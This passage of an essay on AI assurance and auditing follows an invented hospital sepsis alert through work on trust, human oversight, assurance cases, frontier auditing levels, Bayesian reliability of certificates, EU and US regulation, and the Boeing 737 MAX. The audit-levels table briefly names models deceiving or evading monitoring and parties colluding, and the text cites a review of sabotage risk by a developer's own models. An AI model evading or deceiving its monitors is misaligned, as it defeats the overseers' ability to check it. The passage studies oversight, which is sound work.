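Auditors can apply rules only to recorded facts. Knowles and Richards point out that consumer protection, product liability, discrimination and data protection law already cover AI in principle, but that breaches are hard to prove when nobody can see how a system reached its output. They therefore regard documentation as the key to enforcement.

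Developers had already begun to document their models' training data, test results and intended uses, and some researchers compared these documents to nutrition labels on food. Knowles and Richards doubt that the public could use such labels to decide which systems to accept. They want developers to write the documents for outside auditors with the authority to act on them. The proposal extends the work of Richards, who had helped design one format, IBM's AI FactSheets.

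The auditors would need an agreed way to relate evidence to legal and ethical terms, for instance to decide which statistics count as evidence of unfair treatment. Knowles and Richards also suggest something like case law, in which auditors can compare new systems with past decisions about particular systems. The FDA's clearance of the Bayesian Health device shows the appeal and the danger of this idea. Comparing the device with an earlier sepsis product gave the agency a starting point, but the two differ a good deal in the data they use and the patients they cover.

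Documents about a model can also omit what matters to the people it affects. Knowles and Richards note that a biased component may do no harm if the people around it correct for the bias, and that an untrustworthy system may contain a component that works perfectly. An auditor could not learn from the sepsis network's test scores whether the ward has enough nurses to respond.

### Explaining the system to the public

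Knowles and Richards write that explainable AI has "no direct role in promoting public trust in AI". They add that explaining a system's inner workings to the public can erode trust, because it may suggest to people that they need to understand the system, either to decide whether to trust it or to challenge what it does. In their view, the institution should do that work, so that people can live "both unconcerned and unharmed" without technical knowledge.

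They still say that nobody should use an AI in a decision unless its makers can explain to the relevant experts how it arrives at its answers. Read strictly, this could rule out the sepsis alert, since its developers can only test which measurements mattered. The condition is workable only if the results of such tests count as an explanation.

The suggestion that explanations erode trust is a hypothesis, and the opposite assumption is not well supported either. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers on responsible AI that discussed trust in some depth. Of these, 108 connected trust with transparency or explainability, and many assumed that these build trust. In the available evidence, explanations raised trust in some studies and transparency lowered it in others. An experiment could test Knowles and Richards's idea by telling all the patients that a qualified auditor has examined the alert,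 and also telling some of them how the alert works. Their theory predicts that the patients given the explanation would trust the alert less.

Knowles and Richards argue that the public should be able to challenge AI, and that lawsuits would help to build up the case law they want. They reject the objection that people need an explanation of how a system works to contest its decisions. Documentation could tell a challenger who decided that the system was good enough, why they thought so, and why anyone wanted it in the first place, but an explanation of the mechanism would not.

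This reply works well when someone challenges the hospital's choice of alert, but less well when an error affects one person. Suppose a nurse types a patient's temperature as 39.7 instead of 37.9, the alert fires, and the patient has a bad reaction to antibiotics she didn't need. An explanation that listed her temperature as a main factor might help her or her doctor find the mistake, whereas documents about the alert's average performance would not.

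The lawsuits that Knowles and Richards hope for also require someone to know that a system was involved and suspect that it went wrong. They cite legal research suggesting that people are less likely to seek redress for discrimination by AI because it is hard to notice. So the claim holds best for general accounts of how a system works. Telling a person the reasons for a decision that harmed her may do little for her trust, but it gives the institution the cases it needs to learn from.

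### Who trusts what, and for what purpose

In *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022) tried to sort out what other researchers meant by trust. They classified 78 texts collected by a working group at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. They asked five questions of each text, namely who does the trusting, what that person trusts, on what basis, whether the aim is to gain, maintain or restore trust, and why trust is worth having. Each question has three possible answers, which gives up to 243 combinations.

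The person who trusts may be a user, a subject (someone the system affects) or a controller (a developer, buyer or regulator). They may trust the technology, an organisation or the structures around both. The combinations that appeared most coherent were about helping users make better decisions, persuading people to accept AI, and protecting people from harm. Protection from harm usually involved trust in structures, which had been the topic of *The Sanction of Authority*.

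Knowles and colleagues then applied the scheme to 57 papers from the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, about a quarter of those it published from 2018 to 2021. As expected, papers on transparency mostly dealt with users and their decisions. Of 23 papers on fairness, 10 were about trust in the technology itself, although most fairness papers concerned subjects, who can rarely judge a technology and may not know it is there. Papers on accountability contained surprisingly little about regulators or structures. The papers seldom defined trust, so Knowles and colleagues had to infer many of these classifications.

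Several papers also warned that audits might create undeserved trust in a system. An audit that reports good scores on statistical measures of fairness can discourage people from asking about deeper inequalities. The scheme is little help in examining this concern because it puts developers and regulators in one group, and a patient who depends on an audit needs to know whether the person who approved the alert also sells it.

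### Oversight for fallible overseers

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that the people who oversee AI may fail. He was writing about the European Union's proposed AI Act, which required effective human oversight of high-risk systems but gave little guidance on how to achieve it. Ben Green had concluded from a survey of oversight policies that people are mostly unable to do what such policies require.

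Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can change a decision before it takes effect, from second-degree overseers, who review or correct it afterwards. The nurse is in the first group, and an auditor or appeals board is in the second. Overseers of either kind may lack the skill or the right incentives to do the job. The nurse may have no time to think about a warning, and the auditor may want another contract from the same vendor.

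Laux's remedy comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies encourage trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections, courts and the separation of powers are designed on the assumption that officials may abuse their positions, so citizens have some protection if they decide to trust those officials. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight from this idea, mainly for public bodies.

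The first, justification, would require a hospital to show that its overseers are competent, preferably with experiments on how people perform with the algorithm, rather than assume that a nurse will catch the alert's mistakes. Under periodical mandates, auditors would rotate so that none came to depend on one client, but each new auditor would have to learn the system from scratch. Collective decisions make it harder for one careless or corrupt person to determine the result. The proposed Act required two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. Laux says it should have required a third person if the purpose was better judgement, and warns that groups can also amplify their members' errors.

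Laux uses "limited competence" to mean limited powers, so that overseers check each other and none can take over every decision. People affected by a system should also be able to complain, appeal or sue, which he calls justiciability and accountability. Transparency would apply to the oversight itself. The hospital would disclose, in terms a patient can understand, whether a person really reviews the alerts, whether that person uses AI to do it, and how well reviewers did in tests. This gives explanations a public role that Knowles and Richards overlook. The patient may not need to know how the network works, but it is hard for her to complain that a reviewer failed without knowing what the reviewer was supposed to do.

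Laux thinks the principles deal better with bad incentives than with lack of skill, and he has not tested them in practice. Some causes of failure are outside an overseer's control. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier find that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. For example, a nurse who knows about automation bias may still accept a warning unchecked because she has six other patients.

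### What people say about safeguards

The survey by Gillespie and colleagues asked people directly about safeguards. The researchers, at the University of Melbourne, surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with just over 1,000 in each country. They matched the samples to national statistics on age, gender and region as far as they could. Half of the respondents had a university education, probably a larger share than in many of these countries' populations, and these respondents trusted AI more than the others did. KPMG, which sells audit and consulting services, helped to fund the study, but the university team conducted it independently.

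Respondents counted as trusting AI if they were somewhat, mostly or completely willing to trust it. The report calls the remaining 54% "wary", and describes those in richer countries as "unwilling or unsure". The University of Melbourne's press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, states that more than half of people are "unwilling to trust AI". The survey does not support that, because some of the 54% were only unsure.

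Four in five people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if safeguards were in place, such as reliability monitoring, human oversight, international standards and independent third-party assurance. They were predicting their own attitudes, with no consequences if they were wrong. Their answers do not show how much more they would trust a real system, or whether they would distinguish a thorough audit from a superficial one.

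In a statistical model by Gillespie and colleagues, the strongest predictor of trust was an institutional factor, which combined the belief that current laws make AI safe with confidence that governments, companies and other organisations will use AI in the public interest. Its coefficient was 0.62, compared with −0.08 for concern about risks. This fits Knowles and Richards's view that people look to institutions. But confidence that companies will use AI well is already close to trust in AI, and Knowles and Richards deliberately kept trust in companies separate from trust in the rules. The model also cannot show which came first, because someone who already likes AI may see little danger and therefore think the laws are adequate.

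In the survey, 69% of people with high incomes thought existing regulation was sufficient, compared with 28% of those with low incomes. But people with high incomes were also less likely to think AI needed regulation, so some respondents may have answered "sufficient" because they thought little regulation was necessary, not because they thought the existing rules worked. Most people in the survey did not know of any laws or policies that applied to AI, so their opinions of the rules can seldom have been based on knowledge of them.

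The researchers had surveyed 17 of the countries in 2022. Between the two surveys, willingness to rely on AI fell in most of these countries, while the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. In all 17 countries, organisational safeguards became more important to people as a basis for trust. Opinion on whether regulation was adequate did not change overall, so the decline in trust probably had other causes. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people had seen more of AI's mistakes.

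### Safeguards that reassure and safeguards that work

A safeguard can raise trust without justifying it. Laux cites research by Naomi Aoki in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was involved in its decisions. If Green is right that human overseers mostly cannot do their job, much of that additional trust is misplaced. *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article about the AI Act, raises the same concern in its subtitle, a question about whether oversight remedies the risks of AI or induces unwarranted trust.

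Two hospitals might use the same alert and put up the same notice saying that an independent auditor has approved it. At the first hospital, the auditor tests the alert every month and would withdraw approval if its warnings became much less accurate. At the second, the auditor renews approval each year without testing the alert. Patients who read the notice will probably trust both hospitals equally. By the causal test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, trust in the alert is warranted only at the first hospital, because the notice there depends on how accurate the alert is. A survey that asked patients about the notice could not detect this difference.

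Knowles and Richards say that a certificate is good facework only if a genuine audit lies behind it. But they also write that "seeking to earn trust forces one to become more trustworthy". That is true only if somebody can tell real improvement from the appearance of it, and they argue that the public cannot. The pressure has to come from auditors, courts or journalists who can check whether the notice is true, which leaves the question of who checks them. Publishing the auditors' test results, as Laux's transparency principle suggests, would at least let outsiders tell the two hospitals apart.

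Some critics think that compliance is a poor basis for trust. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) argues that certificates, audits and fairness measures favour the perspectives of institutions and developers over those of the communities that AI affects. People who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may have good reasons to distrust a system even if it meets every formal requirement. The paper draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others, and recommends that developers work with communities over long periods and record whom they consulted.

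This would help with the question of who decides what "trustworthy" means, which Knowles and Richards leave open. A community might care most about the patients an alert misses, while the hospital worries about false alarms. Amugongo and colleagues go further and deny that a system can become trustworthy by meeting standards. But patients could have a good relationship with the developers without knowing whether the alert still works after the hospital replaces its laboratory equipment, so somebody still has to test it.

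If the tests are missing or outsiders can't see them, distrust may be the better response. Knowles and colleagues found this view in several of the papers they reviewed, and *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) treats distrust as a crucial part of using AI in a way that respects human autonomy. A nurse can act on this distrust by examining the patient again. The patient can ask whether anyone has checked the alert, but only if she knows about it.

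## Assurance divided among many parties, 2020 to 2026

If the patient asked whether anyone had checked the alert, no single person could give her a full answer, because the vendor, the hospital and the auditor each know a different part of it. "Distributed assurance" is a working term for this situation, not an established theory. Assurance is evidence and argument that a system meets stated claims, produced for others to rely on. It is distributed when several parties each hold part of it and none understands the whole system. The patient then depends on the quality of each part and on whether the parts fit together.

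### Claims that outsiders can check

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders could seldom tell whether the organisations followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), from AI companies, universities and non-profit groups, examined how outsiders could check. They pointed out that passengers trust an airliner because of the technology, norms, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, not because of the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

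The report proposes that developers make verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough to be false and whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and argument. A vendor's promise to act in society's interests is too vague to qualify, but a promise that at least one in five of an alert's warnings will be correct can be checked by counting. A verifiable claim resembles the contract in Jacovi and colleagues' theory, but it can also concern the developer's conduct, such as how it handles patients' data. Verifiable claims therefore cover trust in developers, which Jacovi and colleagues left out.

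Brundage and colleagues sort the means of checking such claims into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms, and make ten recommendations. Institutional mechanisms change people's incentives or make their behaviour visible. They include third-party audits, "red team" exercises in which people look for flaws as an attacker would, payments to outsiders who find bias or safety problems, and shared records of incidents. Sharing incidents is hard to start because a company that reports one embarrasses itself and helps its competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a neutral organisation could collect the incident reports and remove the names.

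Software mechanisms provide evidence about a particular system. An audit trail, for example, records how developers built a system and what it did in use, so investigators can trace the steps that led to an accident. Such evidence can be sound and still mislead non-experts. A vendor may truthfully say it protects records with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about whether a particular patient was in the data. A patient may think this means nobody can learn anything about her from the data, which differential privacy does not guarantee.

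Hardware mechanisms include chips that protect data during processing, precise records of how much computing power a project used, and public funding for computing power so that academics can repeat a company's experiments. In principle, inspectors can track chips much as customs officers track goods, because chips are physical objects that perform a finite number of operations per second. Code and trained models are much harder to track because anyone who has them can easily copy them.

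Most of the ten recommendations call for research, pilots or funding, so they describe what assurance might need rather than what had worked. The report also acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified. Mathematical proof, which engineers use for some safety-critical software, was still at an early stage for learned networks. It was more useful for the ordinary code around them. One analysis of YOLO, a popular program for recognising objects in images, found memory leaks and possible divisions by zero that an assessor examining only the network's weights would have missed.

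### An assurance case for the sepsis alert

Engineers in the nuclear, aviation and defence industries already had a way to combine evidence from many sources, called an assurance case. It is a documented body of evidence with an argument that the evidence supports a top-level claim, such as that a nuclear power plant is safe. In some industries, the regulator must be satisfied with the argument before it grants a safety certificate. Brundage and colleagues describe a widely used format with three elements. A claim is a statement about the system or part of it, evidence is the material that justifies the claim, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A claim that supports a larger one is called a subclaim, and a claim without justification is called an assumption.

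Suppose the invented hospital wants to show that its alert gets patients with sepsis treated sooner, without more false alarms than staff can handle. A small assurance case might rest on five subclaims, with the evidence for them spread across several organisations.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Who holds it | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network catches 80% of septic patients, and one in five of its warnings is correct | Test results; a silent trial on the hospital's own patients | Vendor; hospital committee | The vendor cannot see the ward, and the committee cannot see the training records |
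| The ward runs the version that passed these tests | Release notes; installation log | Vendor; hospital's computer staff | Neither sees the other's records unless a contract provides for it |
| The data reaching the alert resemble the test data | Dashboard of incoming measurements | Hospital's computer staff | How much a given change would affect the score |
| Staff examine flagged patients promptly | Staffing records; response times | Ward managers and nurses | Septic patients whom the alert did not flag |
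| Someone will notice a decline and act on it | Fortnightly checks; audit reports | Committee; outside assessor | Whatever the vendor or the hospital withholds |

The argument connects the rows. If the tested version is running on similar data, it should be about as accurate on the ward as in the tests. If it is accurate and staff respond promptly, patients with sepsis will get treatment sooner. The checks in the last row give some reason to expect this to stay true next year. The case also depends on the assumption that the diagnoses in the hospital's records are right.

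Writing the case down shows where it is weak. For example, if the vendor tested version 3 thoroughly but the hospital runs version 3.1, both can give honest answers and the top claim may still be false. Small doubts also add up. If each of the five subclaims independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 77%. Somebody therefore has to examine the whole argument, because an assessor who has checked only one row cannot vouch for the alert.

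The nurse contributes evidence to one row of this case, and the patient contributes none. Neither needs to understand the network, but both need someone to have assembled the case with enough access to find its gaps.

### A prototype and its first trials

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a procedure for collecting such evidence from an organisation. They use "assurance" in a narrower sense taken from business accounting. In their usage, an audit examines a system's results, usually after its release, and looks for non-compliance. Assurance also covers the development process, continues throughout the system's life and is meant to improve the system.

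The assessor begins by finding the people who fill six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of the communities the system affects. A responsibility matrix shows how involved each role should be at each stage, from choosing the problem to solve to monitoring the finished system. The assessor interviews these people about the stages that concern them, and collects data, code and documents.

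Next, the assessor grades the process and the outcome separately at each stage, on a scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". One pair of grades covers how well the system fits the organisation's existing work. A team gets the lowest grade for process if it never considered how people do the job today, and the lowest grade for outcome if the old way of working was better on every relevant measure. The assessor then gives the whole system one of four grades, one of which is that the assessor had inadequate access. That option is valuable because an assessor who saw too little can use it instead of passing the system with reservations in the small print.

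Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already abandoned it. The researchers interviewed four employees and learned that leaders had pushed for the project to show that the firm was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence it was feasible. The developers had not adequately consulted the intended users, and one designer said they were building something nobody had asked for. The other system, still in testing, helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. One of the seven people interviewed about it, a user, wanted to know how the model affected the people it served but had no way to find out.

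A test of the model alone would miss these problems. The trials also showed how quickly evidence disappears. Three successive teams had worked on the housing system, and staff had left the document project too, so some interviewees could not explain particular choices their predecessors had made. Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation which can afford only one assessment should have it early, when faults are cheaper to fix and the people who know the reasons for these choices are still there.

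The trials tested much less than the full design. The researchers did not collect data, performance records or documentation from either project, so they had no direct evidence about the outcomes they meant to grade. They interviewed nobody from the communities affected by either system, and a user of the housing tool doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions at all. The written procedure gives a role to the people subject to a system's decisions, but the trials do not show that an assessor can learn much from them.

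Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance also reviewed the design and mostly thought it was sound and usable. The researchers had found them through their own contacts, and PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that funded the work. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Such reluctance may be the larger obstacle, since the procedure can only work if companies agree to it.

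### Certificates for the market

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies would have more reason to accept outside assessment if they could profit from the result. It draws on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad discount every seller's claims, so a company that spends money on quality cannot charge more for it. In one survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% agreed that companies with better responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

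Disclosure alone may not solve this, because it puts honest vendors at a disadvantage. A vendor that publishes its alert's weaknesses gives competitors and lawyers useful material that a less open vendor withholds. Papakonstantinou and colleagues therefore propose independent certificates, which would let a company benefit from good results without asking buyers to take its word for them.

They want these certificates to depend on what happens to people once a system is in use, not on how it scores in tests, and to require evidence of benefit as well as of harm avoided. Such evidence is closer to what patients care about than any measure of the network's accuracy, but it is much harder to establish. Boussina and colleagues could not rule out other causes for the fall in deaths at UC San Diego. A certifier would face the same difficulty at every hospital, and a new product would have no outcomes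 to certify.

The lemons problem can recur among certifiers. A hospital that cannot tell a good alert from a bad one may also be unable to tell a strict certifier from a lenient one. Certification therefore helps only if somebody can assess the certifiers, because otherwise vendors would choose the lenient one and buyers would have reason to discount all certificates.

### Evidence that keeps arriving

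A certificate can also go out of date. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue that periodic audits are especially unsuited to AI agents, which are programs that use other software to carry out tasks and can start copies of themselves. The agents may no longer exist by the time an auditor has written a report on them. They take computer security as their model, where organisations moved from occasional checklists to constant monitoring of their defences.

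Their scheme links a regulation to a claim the organisation makes, then to the risk and policy behind the claim, the control meant to enforce it, the evidence that the control works, and the audit of that evidence. The findings go back to the people in charge. In the hospital, a rule about patient safety might lead to a claim about the alert's accuracy, a control that switches the alert off if accuracy falls, and a log showing whether that control works. If the log shows a failure, the hospital knows at once which claim is no longer supported.

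The scheme combines evidence from many tools by converting each result into success or failure and adding these up, first for each claim, then for the system and then for the whole organisation. Lupo and colleagues rated thirteen existing frameworks and found none ready for this kind of continuous assurance, while their own scheme met their standard for readiness. Because they designed both the scheme and the benchmark from the same model of how assurance works, the good score is little evidence that the scheme would detect real failures.

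Reducing results to pass or fail also loses information when performance varies by chance. Suppose exactly one in five of an alert's warnings is correct over the long run, as the vendor promised. If the hospital checks every batch of 100 warnings and records a failure whenever fewer than 20 are correct, the alert will fail about 46% of the time even though it has not changed. The hospital could allow a margin for chance, but it would then take longer to notice a real decline. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing body of research on the same difficulty in systems that sample their outputs from a range of possibilities and do not suit the yes-or-no verdicts of traditional safety engineering.

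Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence and found four broad ways of establishing trust in AI systems, which they call operational, engineering, statistical and containment-based. They propose, as a hypothesis for later studies to test, that the authority an organisation gives to AI should match its safeguards, and that a mismatch leads either to danger or to needless friction. On that view, a hospital would need stronger evidence for an alert that orders antibiotics by itself than for one that asks a nurse to look at the patient.

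### Auditing the whole company

The most detailed proposal of 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), concerns developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It defines an audit as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Unlike most existing assessments, these audits would give auditors deep, secure access to non-public information. In late 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have.

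They want auditors to examine the whole company because correct findings about one part can mislead people about the rest. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can arise. An auditor may examine the public model while a riskier one runs inside the company. The company may change a filter or setting after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A company may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal, so that a thief could run the model without its safeguards. The sepsis case includes similar errors, such as the hospital running version 3.1 while relying on tests of version 3.

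Audits differ in how much they can rule out, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. They estimate the costs only roughly.

| Level | Time and access | What it can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal information | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
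| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, authority to examine any process | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, inspections of hardware, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

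The paper recommends the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible at the time of writing. According to the paper, one of the first audits at the lowest level was the evaluation organisation METR's review of a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its own models.

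The levels help outsiders see what a favourable verdict does not establish. At the first level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, so a pass means roughly that they found no glaring problem, assuming the company was honest. Many people would take "independently audited" to mean far more than that. The scale is untested, since nobody has audited the same company at several levels to find out how many more faults the expensive audits detect.

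Like Lupo and colleagues, Brundage and colleagues want assurance to lapse when the conditions it depends on no longer hold. Each certificate would state those conditions, such as a model version and a safety setting, and a material change would suspend or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change. They propose checking a company's governance once or twice a year, reviewing events such as new releases when they happen, and monitoring the fastest-changing parts automatically. But there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

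To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues recommend that payment not depend on an audit's result, that companies disclose the terms of engagement and that staff observe a waiting period before moving between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they examine. They propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. It could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

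The proposal gives a practical answer to who checks the auditors, though it only moves the final responsibility to a public body that must itself be competent. Some of its authors also work for organisations that could gain business from it, including METR and the product-testing company UL Solutions. That is a reason to want evidence that audits improve safety to come from people who do not sell them, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

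The hospital would still need its own checks even if the model's developer had been audited. Brundage and colleagues expect frontier audits to support separate assessments of how particular organisations use AI. If a vendor built a sepsis alert on a general-purpose model, the audit of that model would add evidence to the hospital's assurance case. The public would usually see a summary of the audit, while the developer's board and sometimes a regulator would see the full report.

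### How much a pass should count

Jacovi and colleagues do not calculate how strongly an assessor's verdict connects users' trust to a system's trustworthiness. The calculation that follows is an extension of their causal test, not part of their theory, and its numbers are invented. It treats a system as either capable or incapable of meeting its contract. Let p be the probability that a system is capable before anyone assesses it, s the probability that a capable system passes, and f the probability that an incapable one passes. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a system is capable once it has passed is

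P(capable | pass) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 700 of 1,000 sepsis alerts on the market are capable, so p is 0.7. An assessor with an s of 0.95 passes 665 of them. If the assessor is strict, with an f of 0.10, it also passes 30 of the 300 incapable alerts. A hospital that buys an alert with a pass then has a 0.96 chance (665 in 695) of getting a capable one. If the assessor is lenient, with an f of 0.80, it passes 240 incapable alerts and the chance falls to 0.73. The hospital learns almost nothing from the lenient assessor's certificate, because its chance was already 0.70 before reading it.

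The two assessors differ in how they treat incapable alerts. Both approve 95% of capable ones, so a vendor with a capable alert might see little difference between them. The lenient assessor's refusals are more informative than its approvals. It fails 35 capable alerts and 60 incapable ones, so an alert that fails has only a 0.37 chance of being capable.

The same quantities show how much users' trust depends on the system. Score a user's trust as 1 if she trusts the alert and 0 if she doesn't. Suppose that a share q of users trust the alert when it passes and distrust it when it fails, while the others pay no attention to the verdict. If the alert changes from capable to incapable and the assessor examines it again, average trust falls by an expected

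q(s − f)

If 80% of users follow the verdict, trust falls by 0.68 with the strict assessor and by 0.12 with the lenient one. If the assessor renews approval without testing anything, s and f are equal and the change has no effect on trust, however many people read the notice. Publicity can raise q, but raising s − f requires better assessment. Trust also cannot fall until the next assessment, because the old verdict stands until then.

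A second assessor can make a pass much more reliable. If two strict assessors judge independently and an alert needs a pass from both, about 632 capable alerts get through but only 3 incapable ones, and the probability that a passing alert is capable rises to 0.995. But the two assessors also reject about 68 capable alerts, while one would have rejected 35.

If both assessors use the same flawed test, however, they pass and fail the same alerts, and the probability stays at 0.96. Many real pairs of assessors would fall between these two cases. If the second assessor passed half of the incapable alerts that the first had missed, 15 would reach the market instead of 3. Two companies that test an alert on the same set of patients from the vendor may look independent on a certificate but share most of their mistakes. Brundage and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2020, that red teams working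 together across companies might become too alike and create a false sense of security. A hospital is therefore likely to learn more from a trial on its own patients than from a second opinion on the vendor's data.

The formulas simplify a good deal, because capability comes in degrees and an assessor may be strict about accuracy but lenient about security. Few buyers could find out an assessor's s and f. Estimating f is especially hard because someone would have to submit systems with known faults and count how many passed. Assessors have approved faulty products, which shows that f can be high in practice.

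### What the law requires and what companies have promised

Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission does not need the developer's invitation for such an assessment, but it is not obliged to carry one out. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must also report serious incidents, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues note.

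They expected similar duties to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026. Just before that date, an amendment postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Until the duties apply, a European hospital that wants this evidence may have to ask for it in its contract with the vendor.

In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate frontier developers. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the two laws fully cover information security and partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, but leave out harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Papakonstantinou and colleagues found no general American requirement that organisations monitor the AI systems they use.

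Other commitments are voluntary. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Earlier that month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI.

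An evaluator embedded in a company could see much more than one who can only query the finished model, so an incapable system should be less likely to pass. The benefit depends on what the evaluator may examine, who pays and whether the company can stop publication. Voluntary arrangements are also easy to end. Papakonstantinou and colleagues recall that Meta disbanded its responsible-AI team and Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society division, and nobody outside either company could prevent it.

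## Failures of assurance and what makes an auditor's verdict informative

A patient who cannot judge a sepsis alert may rely on an auditor, but then she has to trust the auditor, whose work she cannot judge either. The sociologist Susan Shapiro described this problem in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987), which examines people who hand over money, authority or responsibility to someone who is supposed to act for them. If they know that person, they can watch him, complain to him or take their business elsewhere. But bank customers and hospital patients mostly deal with interchangeable strangers, and cannot specify, observe or evaluate what those strangers do. Shapiro calls trust in such cases impersonal.

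Societies protect impersonal trust with guardians, such as licensing boards, inspectors, auditors, rating firms and insurers. But guardians also know more than the people they protect, work out of their sight and use their own discretion, so they have much the same opportunities to cheat or do a poor job as the people they oversee. When a guardian fails, the usual response is to appoint another to watch it, and Shapiro calls the result an inflationary spiral. She answers the old question of who guards the guardians with "Trust does." The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued similarly, in a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, that people need trust because every guarantee is incomplete.

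Shapiro thought guardians had a special problem if the firms they examined also paid them. A bad report usually ends the business relationship, and a single client could provide half or more of an accounting firm's revenue. Guardians also compete for clients, which may lead them to soften their standards. Some swindlers apply for inspection or certification because a pass attracts customers, and they hope for an incompetent or corrupt inspector.

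Controls such as rotating staff and separating their duties make fraud harder, but they also deprive people of the experience and access they need to do the work well. Shapiro admits that her account is very general, and she leaves open why people so seldom take the many opportunities to abuse trust. She identifies where assurance can fail, but finding out how badly it fails, and whether anything helps, requires evidence about particular guardians.

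### The Boeing 737 MAX

Advocates of AI auditing often cite aviation as a model, as Brundage, Avin and colleagues did in 2020. By then, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the 737 MAX in March 2017.

Boeing's own employees did part of the certification work, and some of them, called authorised representatives, could act for the FAA in checking whether designs met its requirements. The most detailed account of what went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

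The new model had larger engines, which made it less stable in certain conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. Boeing expected pilots to cope if MCAS malfunctioned, but did not tell them that it existed. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share this test with the FAA, and was not required to.

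On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the switches that cut power to the part of the tail MCAS was moving. They landed safely. The captain logged the warnings he had seen but did not mention the switches. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft, countered MCAS more than 20 times and crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. In March 2019 a bad sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and all 157 people on board died.

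In Lee and See's account, an operator learns how far to trust a machine from its performance, process and purpose. The pilots could not learn these things about MCAS because they did not know they were operating it. They depended entirely on the certificate the FAA had granted, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

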